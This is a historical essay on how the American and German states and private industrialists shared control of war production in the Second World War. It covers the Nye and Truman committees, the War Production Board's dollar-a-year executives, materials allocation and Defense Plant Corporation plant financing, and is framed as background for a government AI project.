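# Private Industrialists and the State in the Second World War, and What the Record Implies for a Government AI Project

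## Wartime production and the firms it needed

During the Second World War, the American and German governments turned most of their countries' industry over to making weapons. Redirecting a country's factories, materials and labor to war in this way is called state mobilization. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up Victory*, American industry produced 296,000 airplanes, 102,000 tanks and 372,000 artillery pieces in four years. Officials in both countries rationed steel and copper, told factories what to make, limited prices and profits, and at times took plants over, but private companies continued to run most of the factories.

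There is good evidence that the owners of wartime firms lost control to the state, and also that the state needed them so badly that it had to accept their terms. Both can be true because control of a factory consists of several powers, which different people can hold at the same time. The question of who held control has come back because a government that wanted to run an AI project for national security would also find much of what it needed inside private companies.

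### Five kinds of control

1. *Who holds title.* Title is legal ownership of a plant or company, as distinct from running it. During the First World War the US government put about $14 million into new facilities at a New Jersey shipyard. The New York Shipbuilding Company, which owned the land, later acquired them for half a million, according to testimony in the Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936). In the next war a government body, the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), would keep title to many plants and lease them to private firms.
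2. *Who manages.* Managerial control is the power to run a plant day to day, whoever owns it. In 1918 a subsidiary of the chemical company du Pont ran the Old Hickory powder plant, which the government had paid for.
3. *Who decides what is made.* The last American car of the war years left the line on February 10, 1942, on orders from Washington. Car companies then used their plants and workers to make tanks and aircraft engines.
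4. *Who keeps the income.* Under a 1934 law, the Vinson-Trammell Act, a private yard building a navy ship could keep a profit of up to 10 percent of the contract price and owed anything above that to the Treasury. The yard's owners still owned it, but they had no legal claim to the last dollar it earned.
5. *Who writes the rules.* In March 1941 federal officials ordered aluminum producers to fill defense orders before all others. That changed what every aluminum company could do without touching anybody's title. Some of the officials writing such rules were dollar-a-year men, executives who worked for the government for a token dollar while still drawing their company pay.

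A car company in 1942 had kept some of the five powers and lost others, so whether the state had pushed it aside depends on which power one means. Its shareholders still owned it and its managers stayed in their jobs, but they could no longer choose what to build. The company kept part of its income, under rules that officials in Washington wrote. William Knudsen, a senior production official there since 1940, had come directly from the presidency of General Motors.

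### The "merchants of death"

Business and government went into the war distrusting each other, and each side could point to the First World War for its reasons.

The public charge against business was that arms makers had steered the country into war in 1917 for profit. The charge took its name from *The Merchants of Death*, a 1934 bestseller by the university instructor Helmuth Engelbrecht and the journalist Frank Hanighen. The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* describes the book as more even-tempered than its title. That September, a special Senate committee under Gerald Nye, a North Dakota Republican, opened hearings on the arms industry. In his *Message to the Senate on the Manufacture of Arms and Munitions* (1934), Roosevelt urged senators to support the committee generously. The Nye Committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J.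 P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont. According to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*, it found little hard evidence of a conspiracy. The committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) accused companies of what amounted to bribery abroad but conceded that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars.

Four of the seven members, including Nye, nevertheless recommended nationalization, the lasting transfer of an industry to state ownership. The Press Association's *Munition Makers* reported in April 1936 that the other three preferred strict control. Neither proposal was adopted. The Senate had already cut off the committee's funding, after Nye suggested that the late President Wilson had kept essential information from Congress before the 1917 declaration of war. The inquiry's main legislative legacy was three neutrality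 acts.

The committee's work on wartime buying holds up better than its conspiracy charge, the best-known and weakest part of the inquiry, because much of it rests on company letters and the minutes of government boards. The Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on War Department Bills S. 1716-S. 1722 Relating to Industrial Mobilization* (1936) describes what it calls "strikes" by industry. In the fall of 1917 the War Department badly needed more smokeless powder, and du Pont by its own account controlled about 90 percent of the country's capacity to make it. The government offered to pay all expenses, advance $1 million toward profit and let arbitrators decide any further profit. Du Pont's board refused. Pierre du Pont, one of the ten largest shareholders, wrote that the directors could not agree to "allowing our own patriotism to interfere with our duties as trustees." The government threatened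 to build the plant itself and appointed a man with apparently no experience of making powder, whom du Pont declined to help. After three months' delay the two sides signed a contract under which a du Pont subsidiary built the Old Hickory plant at no risk to itself. The subsidiary made $1,961,560 from a few weeks of operation.

Copper negotiations went much the same way. The War Industries Board, which directed production in that war, offered 22½ cents a pound in August 1917. Producers refused, although federal investigators soon put their average cost at 13.6 cents. Six weeks later the board settled at 23½ cents.

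The Senate Munitions Committee admitted that it had found only occasional cases of this kind. Its explanation was that industry usually got what it wanted without having to refuse. The committee may be right, but its explanation would fit almost any record, including one in which most firms cooperated.

Businessmen entered the Second World War with grievances against the government. Reviewing the historian Mark Wilson's book *Destructive Creation*, the economist Thomas Duncan (2017) lists the regulation, government seizures and excess profits tax of the First World War, then the "merchants of death" label, then a New Deal that put the government into the electricity business through the Tennessee Valley Authority. Many firms had also suffered when war orders stopped in 1918. Wilson concludes that business and government were "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners" in the Second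 World War. Duncan thinks Wilson's evidence is more mixed, since large firms also benefited from tax loopholes and prime contracts.

### Why neither government could build its own industry

Seizing a company's plant was a poor remedy when the company refused a government order. Bernard Baruch, who had run the War Industries Board in the First World War, testified that he could not recall the government taking over a single important industrial concern. The government had nobody to run one, he said, and "the mere process of change would destroy efficiency at the outset." Courts also read the Constitution as requiring full payment for whatever the government took, so an owner who held out had little to lose. The one large takeover of that war was of the railroads, on terms that ensured the companies could not lose money.

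A court-appointed master reached a similar view when the government later sued the Bethlehem companies over their wartime shipbuilding profits. He found that seizing the yards would not have produced the ships, because the government needed Bethlehem's organization and had no power to make an unwilling organization perform. The Senate Munitions Committee quoted this with alarm. It also reported a contrary case, in which New York Shipbuilding expanded its yard only after officials threatened to commandeer it. Even then, the company first secured favorable terms for buying the new facilities afterward.

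Strictly speaking, the master's argument is about managers and engineers, since shareholders don't build ships. Shareholders had leverage because the people who could build ships worked for companies whose boards answered to them, and du Pont's board gave its duty to shareholders as its reason for refusing. A government that could have kept those companies working without the owners' consent would have been in a much stronger position.

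The US government would have struggled to build its own wartime industry from scratch. In the mid-1930s the Army manufactured its own rifles, cartridges and field artillery, and the Navy built half of the battleships, but the war called for a far wider range of goods. The military historian Alan Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that military planners surveyed some 30,000 firms that supplied 70,000 different items the Army needed. Car making alone involved more than 1,000 primary contractors, tens of thousands of subcontractors and half a million workers, and it ended up supplying about a fifth of all American munitions. When industrialists surveyed defense production in 1941, the worst shortage they found was of machine tools, the lathes and presses that cut and shape metal parts. New state factories would have had to wait for the same tools.

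Officials also lacked the knowledge to direct war production. The Army and Navy's joint planning board estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real figure was close to a million. The Army had founded an Industrial College in 1924 to teach officers how to manage such production. Hugh Johnson, a general who had worked on mobilization in the First World War, complained that most of the instructors "never even ran a peanut stand." About 1,000 officers had passed through the college by December 1941, while wartime procurement employed some 25,000.

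Germany's position was similar, though its government had fewer scruples about compulsion. The Treaty of Versailles had left the country with little arms industry, and private companies such as the steel and arms maker Krupp had much of the expertise needed to rebuild it. The chemical company IG Farben had the leading process for turning coal into motor fuel, which Germany badly needed because it had little oil. In 1937, after private steelmakers balked at smelting low-grade German ore, the Nazi state founded its own large steel company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring. The state could therefore build new industry at great expense, but it could not have replaced the existing companies that way before the war it was planning.

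### The agencies, 1933 to 1945

Germany began rearming after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the central bank from that March and the economics ministry from 1934, financed the early stages and rationed foreign currency, which gave officials power over any firm that needed imported materials. In October 1936 Hermann Göring took charge of the Four Year Plan, a program to prepare the economy for war, partly by replacing imports with German fuel, rubber and ore. Hitler created a separate ministry for armaments and munitions in March 1940 under the engineer Fritz Todt. Todt died in a plane crash in February 1942, and Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, replaced him. Speer relied heavily on committees of company engineers, and in September 1943 he gained control of most civilian production as well.

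Roosevelt set up one body after another, usually without abolishing the previous one. The dates and powers given here come from Gropman, except the War Production Board's closing date.

| Body | Active | Who led it and what it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | May 1940 – October 1941 | Seven advisers, including Knudsen; no chairman and no authority to give orders |
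| Office of Production Management | January 1941 – January 1942 | Knudsen, with the labor leader Sidney Hillman; limited power over priorities, little over civilian production |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | September 1941 – January 1942 | Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, in practice; set priorities and cut back civilian goods |
| War Production Board (WPB) | January 1942 – November 1945 | Nelson; could make any producer accept war orders, requisition property and allocate materials |
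| Office of War Mobilization | From May 1943 | James Byrnes; settled disputes between the other agencies |

The early bodies failed mostly because they lacked authority, and partly because Roosevelt wasn't ready to confront business. He needed firms to convert willingly, as the National WWII Museum's *Becoming the Arsenal of Democracy* puts it, so he recruited Knudsen. The limits of this approach showed in July 1941, when Leon Henderson, the New Dealer in charge of prices and civilian supply, ordered a cut in future car production. The industrialists at the Office of Production Management, who wanted to keep producing for civilians, contested his authority, and Roosevelt handed civilian supply to them in August. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote that in a capitalist country, a government preparing for war has to "let business make money out of the process or business won't work."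 Gropman (1996) quotes the line in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, citing the historian Robert Cuff.

Roosevelt could ask for more after Pearl Harbor, and the War Production Board's (WPB) most effective instrument was its control of materials. Earlier agencies had assigned priorities to orders by urgency, but this system broke down because every buyer claimed its orders were urgent. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942 and fully in force by the third quarter of 1943, each subcontractor listed the steel, copper and aluminum needed to make one unit of its product. The lists went through the main contractors to the Army, Navy and other buying agencies, and then to the WPB. Every quarter, the WPB divided the expected supply among those agencies, which passed allotments back down the same chain. A factory could not get these metals without an allotment, so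 officials could decide in broad terms what it made, while its owners kept title and its managers ran the shop floor. However, WPB chairman Donald Nelson left weapons buying to the Army and Navy, which gave them much of the power over individual companies.

### What each kind of record can show

No single archive covers all five powers. Personnel records show who held which office and who paid him. For example, William Spruance left du Pont in December 1917 to become an officer in the Army's Ordnance Department and returned to the company in February 1919. These moves are fair evidence of where his loyalties may have lain, but they do not show how he decided any particular contract. Investment and profit accounts are much better evidence of ownership and income, since they show who paid for a plant and who kept its earnings, but they seldom show who chose the product.

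Seizure orders and court cases show what a government could do to a company that refused to cooperate. They also make the relationship look more hostile than it usually was, because firms that settled quietly never went to court. Contracts, including those of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, are more useful for understanding ordinary dealings. They set out, at least on paper, who would manage the work, who would bear the risk and what fee the company would receive.

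Private letters and minutes matter because refusals can stay hidden. Some of the 1917 cases were not widely known until the Senate hearings 16 years later. German company and ministry archives also show what managers wanted and feared, though bombing and deliberate destruction left gaps. The postwar trials of German industrialists put many such papers on the record, along with testimony from men who faced prison and had a strong motive to say the regime had forced them.

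Statistical studies compare hundreds or thousands of firms, so they can show whether a famous case was typical. They depend on figures recorded at the time, such as contract values, output and profits. These figures look the same whether a manager accepted an order gladly or because he expected a seizure if he refused.

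## Personnel records: company executives inside the War Production Board

Senior government posts paid about $10,000 a year, and Donald Nelson, the War Production Board's chairman, did not believe the executives he wanted would give up their private incomes for that. So he relied on dollar-a-year men, who stayed on their companies' payrolls. Other executives served for no government pay at all, and critics did not distinguish between the two groups.

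An executive still paid by his company might have to make decisions that affected it. Nelson announced two rules on January 28, 1942, two weeks after he took over. No man could make a decision involving his own company, and nobody could come directly from an industry to head the branch of the board that dealt with it. As a result, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the wartime government, many branches came under men who knew little about the industry they directed. This conflicted with Nelson's reason for hiring executives, which was that they knew how industry worked.

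He did not keep to the January rule on branch heads for long. In September 1942, TIME reported, he put Hiland Batcheller, the president of a steel company, in charge of the iron and steel branch. This clearly broke the rule, but Batcheller was very well qualified. He was an expert in making alloy steel, which was then the worst part of the steel shortage, and two years earlier he had urged the government to stock up on nickel, chrome and tungsten.

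Businessmen held most of the top production posts, in an agency that grew from 6,000 employees in January 1942 to 18,000 six months later.

| Name | Business background | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| William Knudsen | President of General Motors | Head of the Office of Production Management; from January 1942 an Army lieutenant general advising on production |
| Donald Nelson | Chief merchandising executive at Sears | Chairman of the WPB from January 1942 |
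| Charles E. Wilson | President of General Electric | WPB vice chairman for production from September 1942 |
| Ferdinand Eberstadt | Investment banker | Chairman of the Army-Navy Munitions Board, then WPB vice chairman for materials from September 1942 |
| William Jeffers | President of the Union Pacific railroad | Rubber Director from September 1942 |
| Hiland Batcheller | President of Allegheny-Ludlum Steel | Head of the WPB's iron and steel branch from September 1942 |

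Not all of the executives at the War Production Board kept their company jobs. Wilson gave up the presidency of General Electric, and his predecessor came back to run the company until Wilson returned in 1944.

### What the board could make a company do

How much these executives mattered depended on what the War Production Board could order. Its legal powers covered most of the economy, although according to its *War Production in 1944* (1945), it used them as sparingly as it could. For most companies, these powers meant rules about whose orders came first, what they could no longer make and how much metal they could buy.

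Officials began issuing priority ratings for special military orders in the summer of 1940. A supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first, however long other customers had been waiting. The first ratings were A, B and C, each with ten grades. Soon so many orders carried an A that officials added A-1-a, then AA, then AAA. A contractor could also extend his rating to any material he judged necessary for the work. By June 1942 manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 applications a week, and a high rating did little to guarantee that they would get steel.

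Limitation orders were blunter. They stopped or capped production of an article except on military contracts. The government issued about 350 of them during the war, most in 1942, along with some 400 orders that banned particular uses of scarce materials, such as chrome in car trim or baby carriages. Two of Nelson's orders, in February and May 1942, ended production of more than 400 civilian products made with iron or steel. Gropman notes that this added to the suffering of many small firms that could not convert to war work. Their owners kept the firms and their managers but lost their market, on the orders of an agency where executives from much larger companies held senior posts. They could take their cases to an Appeals Division, which Nelson had a policy of never overruling.

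By mid-1942 the priority ratings had stopped working, and the board tried to replace them with direct allotments of metal to each plant. Each manufacturer filed a schedule of its products, stocks and needs, and the board authorized its purchases for the quarter. Large industrialists and the Army attacked the scheme as unworkable. Critics pointed out that a producer whose papers were lost would have to close, even if it was making a vital part for a bombsight. The Army may have had another motive, since the scheme would have replaced the priority system the services had built.

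Eberstadt, who took over materials in September 1942, had several rival plans for allocating them to choose from. A board committee had returned from England favoring the British system for allocating steel. A group of car industry engineers wanted to give each main contractor warrants for the metal in its contracts. The services wanted a fixed percentage of each material, to distribute as they pleased. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Budget Bureau's history, Eberstadt shut the groups in a room together, along with some British advisers whom the board had flown over, and came out with a compromise, the Controlled Materials Plan.

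Suppose the Army wanted tanks in the last quarter of 1943. The tank builder listed the steel, copper and aluminum that it and its suppliers needed, and the Army added this to its other needs and sent the total to the board. The board's Requirements Committee compared that total with requests from the Navy, the Maritime Commission and other claimants, twelve in all, and with the metal that mills were likely to produce that quarter. The categories of metal were narrow, including 13 kinds of carbon steel and 21 classes of aluminum. The committee divided the metal among the claimants, and Nelson had the final say.

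The Army then received an allotment of each metal and divided it among its programs. The tank builder kept what it needed and passed the rest of its share down the chain of suppliers, so that a forge at the end could order steel from a mill. Ratings no longer affected the delivery of these metals, so every approved program had an equal claim once the committee had divided the supply.

Tanks also needed valves, motors and bearings, which were often scarcer than metal. In February 1943 the board began a general system for scheduling these parts. For the scarcest ones, a buyer needed the board's approval before placing an order. The board could name the plant that would fill the order, and the plant had to accept if the buyer met its regular price and terms.

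The Army, not the steel and car executives at the board, chose which company would build the tank. The board's industry divisions had more say over parts schedules and over metal for repairs and civilian goods, so an executive who wanted to favor his old company would have had his best chances there. The plan also gave some power directly to companies. A prime contractor could decide how much metal each of its subcontractors received without sending anyone to Washington.

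### The Truman Committee and Nelson's reply

In February 1941 Harry Truman, a little-known Missouri Democrat who had once run a small business, warned the Senate that defense contracts would make big companies bigger and ruin small ones. The Senate gave him a committee to investigate. On January 15, 1942 the committee published a report that called for a single head of war production and attacked the dollar-a-year men at the Office of Production Management, the WPB's predecessor. Glotzer (1942), in *The Truman and Vinson Reports*, and Howe (1942), in *What the Truman Report Revealed And What Should Be Done About It*, quoted the report at length in the socialist press but thought it too mild.

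The committee accused these executives of bias, not bribery. It wrote that they "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions" they had reached as managers. They had to approve all important contracts, so contracts had to fit their ideas about business. According to the committee, they naturally believed that only large companies could handle defense work and that smaller ones should not get prime contracts. They did not think that producers of strategic materials should have to add capacity that might hurt their postwar profits, even at government expense, or that big manufacturers should have to convert to war production. Such companies could keep their existing plants on profitable civilian work and run additional ones, built with public money, largely on their own terms.

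The committee's examples included producers of copper, lead and zinc, who had held back increases in output to get better prices. The government then signed contracts that raised the price of copper by 42 percent and of zinc by 33 percent for output above the 1941 level. To refute manufacturers who said that taxes left no real profit in defense contracts, the committee also cited the combined profits of Ford, Chrysler and General Motors, which reached $431 million in the first nine months of 1941, compared with $408 million in 1940 and $296 million in 1939.

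The profit figures don't quite do that, because they combine defense work with car sales. They are better evidence that carmakers had a strong reason to keep making cars. The metals case shows that producers held out and were paid for doing so, but not that their colleagues in Washington arranged this. The government had also given in to copper producers in the previous war.

The committee wanted the executives to leave their companies' payrolls and draw government salaries. Howe thought this would change nothing because, as the committee itself had remarked, such men dealt with companies where they "naturally expect to be employed in the future." Howe seems right. Wilson, for example, resigned from General Electric and then went back to it, so the remedy would not have affected him.

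Nelson told the committee on January 28 that he could not organize war production without the men industry lent him. According to the Truman Library's press caption *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman*, he also complained that the senators were scaring off businessmen he badly needed. TIME saw the open quarrel as a hopeful sign, since disputes at the old agency had died away without settling anything.

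Nelson kept his executives, and in June 1942 the committee complained again of their "subconscious gravitation to their own industries," according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. The senators objected to the executives' company salaries, not to businessmen taking part in the war effort. The committee leaned strongly toward putting businessmen instead of career officers in charge of military purchasing, which concedes most of Nelson's argument about who had the necessary knowledge.

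### Did executives protect the car industry?

The car industry is the obvious test of the committee's charge. It used 80 percent of the country's rubber, 34 percent of its lead and 13 percent of its copper, and it kept making cars until two months after Pearl Harbor. In 1941 the industrialists at the Office of Production Management had resisted a cut in car production and gained control of civilian supply. This is what one would expect if executives were protecting their firms.

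The industry's later record also makes the delay look bad, because it shows that car plants and their workers could make military equipment. During the war, car companies built 455,522 of the country's 812,615 aircraft engines, about 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts, and 27,000 complete aircraft. A government pamphlet, *Conversion*, put the United States five years behind the Axis countries in converting to war production.

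Another explanation for the delay is that the government had not yet ordered enough weapons to fill the car plants. When the United States entered the war, about 15 percent of its industrial production was for military use. Companies did not make weapons without government orders, and a procurement officer who went far enough beyond the money Congress had appropriated would have committed a crime. Congress then appropriated almost $100 billion in six months, and over the same period purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion in contracts, more than the American economy had ever produced in a year. Manufacturers were now eager for war work, partly because limitation orders were closing off their civilian business. Carmakers that kept to civilian production in mid-1941 had not been offered orders on the scale of 1942.

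Some of the delay also looks like disorganization. About a month after Pearl Harbor, Knudsen met the carmakers and asked whether they could make machine guns or wanted to try, and if not, whether they knew anyone who could. The story comes from Bruce Catton, Nelson's public relations officer. Gropman warns that Catton was hardly unbiased, but adds that all sources agree the Office of Production Management was a failure. If the story is accurate, Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, did not know what the car industry could make even 18 months into the defense program. That would weaken Nelson's case for the executives at least as much as Truman's case against them.

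Better evidence for the charge comes from other industries, after the country had entered the war and had money to spend. On March 14, 1942, Robert Guthrie, a businessman at the WPB, resigned over the slow conversion of plants that made refrigerators, radios, carpets and other consumer goods, which he blamed on the dollar-a-year men. Nelson accepted his resignation to keep the peace. But the board's own Planning Committee had agreed with Guthrie on important points in a report on conversion, and after the public outcry the board sent the report to all branches, almost as an order. The board began issuing many limitation orders, and many of the executives who had wanted business as usual left. By April 21 Nelson could tell the Truman Committee that the conversion program would be complete by the end of May.

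It is fair to conclude that some executives shielded their industries, because neither peacetime politics nor a lack of appropriations can explain this delay. They could do so only until their superiors insisted. The conclusion is weaker for cars, because Roosevelt, Congress and the Army were also moving slowly in 1941. Faster conversion was not always better, either. In the rush of 1942, the Army had locomotive plants making tanks when it needed locomotives more.

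### The Army and the economists

The WPB's executives never controlled the buying of weapons. Nelson had the legal power to take it over, but he told the Truman Committee that he had never seriously considered doing so. He said the men he needed could not have done that work "without having subjected themselves to great criticism." They would have been buying from the industries they came from. Suspicion of dollar-a-year men therefore helped keep purchasing in military hands, but Nelson's critics soon decided that the military should not control it. About a year after the board's creation, the Truman Committee complained that he had delegated most of his powers to the War and Navy Departments and to a series of "czars" for particular products.

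Gropman doubts that Nelson could have won a fight over purchasing, because the Army and Navy had bought their own weapons since the eighteenth century. Executives did have some influence on purchasing, since Nelson encouraged the board's ablest procurement men to transfer to the services' buying offices.

The armed services wanted control over more than purchasing. In May 1942 General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, sent Nelson a plan to put the board and the whole economy under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nelson refused, but officers still sat on committees at every level of the board, where they could delay decisions they disliked.

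The Planning Committee was the strongest counterweight inside the board to both the executives and the military officers. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, was a 33-year-old economist who had come into defense work through the Commerce Department. TIME reported that the other members were Thomas Blaisdell, an economist who had worked for several New Deal agencies, and Frederick Searls, a mining engineer. They had no administrative duties and could not give orders, but they could add up what the services were asking for.

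In January 1942 the year's military programs totaled about $60 billion, but the board estimated that industry could produce about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10 percent and still fell far short of the programs. On October 6 Nathan presented a report showing that the programs for 1943 had reached $115 billion, more than the country could make. He argued that impossible targets reduced useful output, because factories got ahead on easy items and fell behind on the hard ones needed to complete a weapon. Generals and admirals defended their programs at the meetings that followed, but Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs to revise the total. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November 12.

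Nathan had won an argument about the size of the whole war program, which mattered more than any single contract. But he needed Nelson and the president to act on it, and the military services still decided what to cut from their own programs.

The board also limited the role of companies on its industry advisory committees, of which it set up more than 750. Members paid their own expenses, received no confidential information and could only advise. Employees of trade associations could not join. Oil companies had a larger formal part in running their own industry than steel or car companies did. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, managed petroleum outside the board, took his deputy from the oil industry and, under an agreement with the Justice Department's antitrust officials, used industry committees to plan and carry out programs.

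### What staff lists leave out

Wilson had run General Electric and Eberstadt an investment bank, so both would be classed as businessmen on a staff list. Those backgrounds would not have helped anyone predict which of them would side with the generals. The two men spent the winter of 1942–43 fighting each other. Eberstadt had come to the board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board and had the Army's support. Wilson, who was supposed to direct production schedules, was trying to win back powers that Nelson had given the services, and he wanted control of the industry divisions under Eberstadt. In February 1943 Nelson moved many of the divisions to Wilson, and less than two weeks later he asked Eberstadt to resign.

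Job titles are also a poor guide, because Nelson kept changing what they meant. According to *WPB Policy Documentation*, an article in an archivists' journal, frequent reorganization affected even continuing work such as the control of steel and copper. An order of November 11, 1942 turned the industry branches into divisions and gave each primary responsibility for production in its field. By the end of the year, Batcheller therefore had a much more powerful job than the one he accepted in September, which made Nelson's earlier decision to waive his rule more important.

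Some influential people were never on the list, such as the representatives whom big corporations kept in Washington to deal directly with the board. A small manufacturer usually had to go through a field office, which could not make decisions until early 1943. Nelson appointed labor advisers and eventually two labor vice chairmen, but labor's representatives still felt that they were "on the outside looking in."

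Personnel records are least useful for testing the Truman Committee's central claim, that executives favored large companies without meaning to. An executive could obey both of Nelson's rules and still believe that only a large company could build an aircraft engine. Large companies did get most of the contracts, which is consistent with the claim. But the Army and Navy placed those contracts, and procurement officers who were short of time had their own reasons to turn first to large companies such as General Motors.

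## Investment and profit accounts: who paid for and owned the American plants

In 1940, many of the factories that large companies needed to carry out Army and Navy contracts did not exist. Somebody had to pay for the buildings and machines, though nobody knew whether the United States would enter the war or how long the orders would last. The accounts of who paid, on what terms, and who owned the plants afterward are the best available evidence on ownership and income, although the government kept some of them badly.

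### The Curtiss-Wright loan

In May 1940 Roosevelt asked for enough capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American companies had built about 30,000 between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, and only three companies supplied high-performance engines. In mid-June William Knudsen, who had just joined the government's new advisory commission on defense, asked Jesse Jones to finance a large engine plant near Cincinnati that the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright would operate. Jones ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government lender dating from the Depression.

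American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* gives the terms, which the commission meant to reuse in other industries:

1. The RFC would lend the full cost of the plant at 3 percent, which was below the market rate, and take a mortgage on it.
2. The company would repay the principal only out of engine sales to the Army and Navy, at $800 an engine.
3. The RFC would lend another $22 million for working capital, free of interest.
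4. Curtiss-Wright would hold title to the plant and keep it after the war.

At 12,000 engines a year, repayments would have come to $9.6 million a year, or $48 million over five years of full production. *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason 2020) treats 12,000 as the size of the whole contract, which would limit total repayments to $9.6 million. The number makes more sense as a yearly figure, since the working-capital loan alone was more than twice $9.6 million.

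Even with a loan to Curtiss-Wright, the government would have supplied the money for the factory. The services would have paid $800 more for each engine, and the company would have passed that money to the RFC until it had repaid the loan and owned the factory. Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, protested that the manufacturer was borrowing "without pledging his own credit in any way." Donald Nelson, who was also working for the commission, called a free plant on top of substantial profits "unwarranted and unnecessary." Jones pushed the loan through, but Curtiss-Wright turned it down.

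According to a postwar Army Air Forces study, aircraft companies did not want to pay for expansion because military orders might stop long before the plants had paid for themselves. That was a strong reason not to build a plant with their own money, but a weaker reason to refuse this loan, because the repayments would stop if the orders did, and the RFC would have a claim on the plant. Bossie and Mason think the company would still have been in great financial difficulty. But if Durr described the terms correctly, its loss on the plant seems limited to the land, the only capital cost it was to pay itself.

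The law on profits explains the refusal better. Congress had capped the company's profit at 8 percent of the contract price, or $800 on an engine priced at, say, $10,000. The extra $800 was a repayment that would go straight to the RFC, but auditors might have counted some or all of it as profit because it was buying the company a factory. Any amount they included would have made the company's profits look larger than they were and used up part or all of what the cap allowed. Congress later dropped the cap.

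### Public title, private management

Durr had worked out an alternative some weeks earlier, when his deputy Hans Klagsbrunn asked how he would organize the defense program. He thought that if the government put up most of the money, it should own the plants and lease them to existing companies, because it did not have time to learn how to run them. Klagsbrunn wrote the necessary powers into a bill that became law on June 25, 1940. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio warned that a government corporation of this kind "may do anything," including farming. In August the RFC set up the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC).

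A Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) plant usually began with a request from the Army, the Navy or, later, the War Production Board. The DPC paid for the plant and kept title to it, and the manufacturer leased and operated it. The lease normally gave the company an option to buy the plant after the war. The company could lose money by running the plant badly, but the government bore the loss if peace came early and the plant was no longer needed. This was an early form of what officials now call a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant.

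Curtiss-Wright eventually agreed to lease its plant from the Defense Plant Corporation, which would own it, for one dollar a year. The token rent was not a gift to the company, because Curtiss-Wright would have passed a full rent on to the Army in the price of the engines.

According to American Affairs, a company leasing a plant from the DPC also had more say over how it ran the plant than one working for a management fee in a plant that the Army or Navy owned directly. Du Pont's fee for its plutonium work would be one dollar. Duncan counts the spread of cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which repaid a firm's costs and added a fee agreed in advance, among the main features of the buildup. Managers under these contracts did not risk company money, but they had to justify their spending to government auditors.

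Many bankers and industrialists disliked the leases. The president of the Investment Bankers Association, Emmet Connely, asked what would happen to "these new government-financed plants when the emergency ends." The advisory commission's pro-business members met with financiers and came up with two ways to use private money instead.

One way to finance a new plant was the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, announced in August 1940. A manufacturer borrowed from a bank to build the plant, and the government repaid the cost in 60 equal monthly installments, or $100,000 a month for a $6 million plant. The manufacturer could then buy the plant from the government, for instance at cost minus depreciation. But the payments began only after the plant was finished and the government had certified it, and until then neither the company nor its bank could be sure of being repaid. The government also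 had to have enough cash on hand to pay off the whole balance, so it would have been paying a bank interest on money it already had.

The government also offered a tax concession. From October 1940, a company could deduct the cost of an approved defense plant from its taxable income at 20 percent a year, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. On a $1 million building, it could deduct $200,000 a year rather than $50,000. The company owned the plant throughout and kept any value it had in peacetime.

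| Arrangement | Who put up the money | Wartime title | If orders stopped early | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan offered to Curtiss-Wright | RFC | Company | RFC had a mortgage on the plant | Company kept the plant |
| Emergency Plant Facilities contract | Company and its bank | Company, until the government had repaid the cost | Company and bank carried the risk until certification | Company could buy the plant |
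| Five-year write-off | Company | Company | Company lost the orders but kept the deduction | Company kept the plant |
| DPC lease | DPC | DPC | DPC had an empty plant | Company could buy the plant |

Companies used the write-off for about $6.5 billion of facilities, most of them small. The War Department's certificates averaged less than $300,000. Bossie and Mason argue that these were the safest investments, with an obvious use in peacetime, and that companies would probably have made them anyway. Klagsbrunn thought the write-off shortened the period of risk but did not remove it. The commission quarreled over who deserved a certificate until Congress took away its power to issue them.

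The government could take on risk without owning the equipment. Machine-tool makers had lost heavily when the Army canceled its orders after the First World War, and most were too small to take that risk again. So the DPC ordered tools before any factory needed them and paid 30 percent in advance. The maker returned the advance if a private buyer appeared; otherwise, the DPC took the tool. These orders accounted for nearly half of the machine tools made in the country between 1941 and 1945. Of almost $2 billion in orders, only $23 million worth of tools went into storage. From 1942 the armed services also guaranteed $10.3 billion in bank loans to contractors, with losses of about 0.06 percent.

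The war went on until 1945 and losses were low, but that does not prove the companies were foolish to worry in 1940. The government was able to get a lot of production by promising to cover heavy losses that never occurred.

### How much of the new industry was public

The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) financed more than 2,300 facilities, worth $9.2 billion. By the end of the war it owned 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber capacity, 90 percent of its magnesium capacity, 71 percent of the capacity to build aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58 percent of aluminum smelting and refining capacity. Overall, it owned between 10 and 12 percent of American industrial capacity. It owned factories and machines, not shares in the companies that ran them, whereas the government has recently taken shares in firms such as Intel.

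Bossie and Mason estimate that the DPC financed about one-third of the industrial capacity the country added around the war. They put total federal investment in war industries at about $20 billion, more than two-thirds of the whole. American Affairs credits the DPC alone with roughly two-thirds, which is too high to fit the dollar figures. If $20 billion was a little over two-thirds, the total was somewhat under $30 billion, and the DPC's $9.2 billion was about a third of it. The Army, the Navy and other agencies paid for most of the remaining public share.

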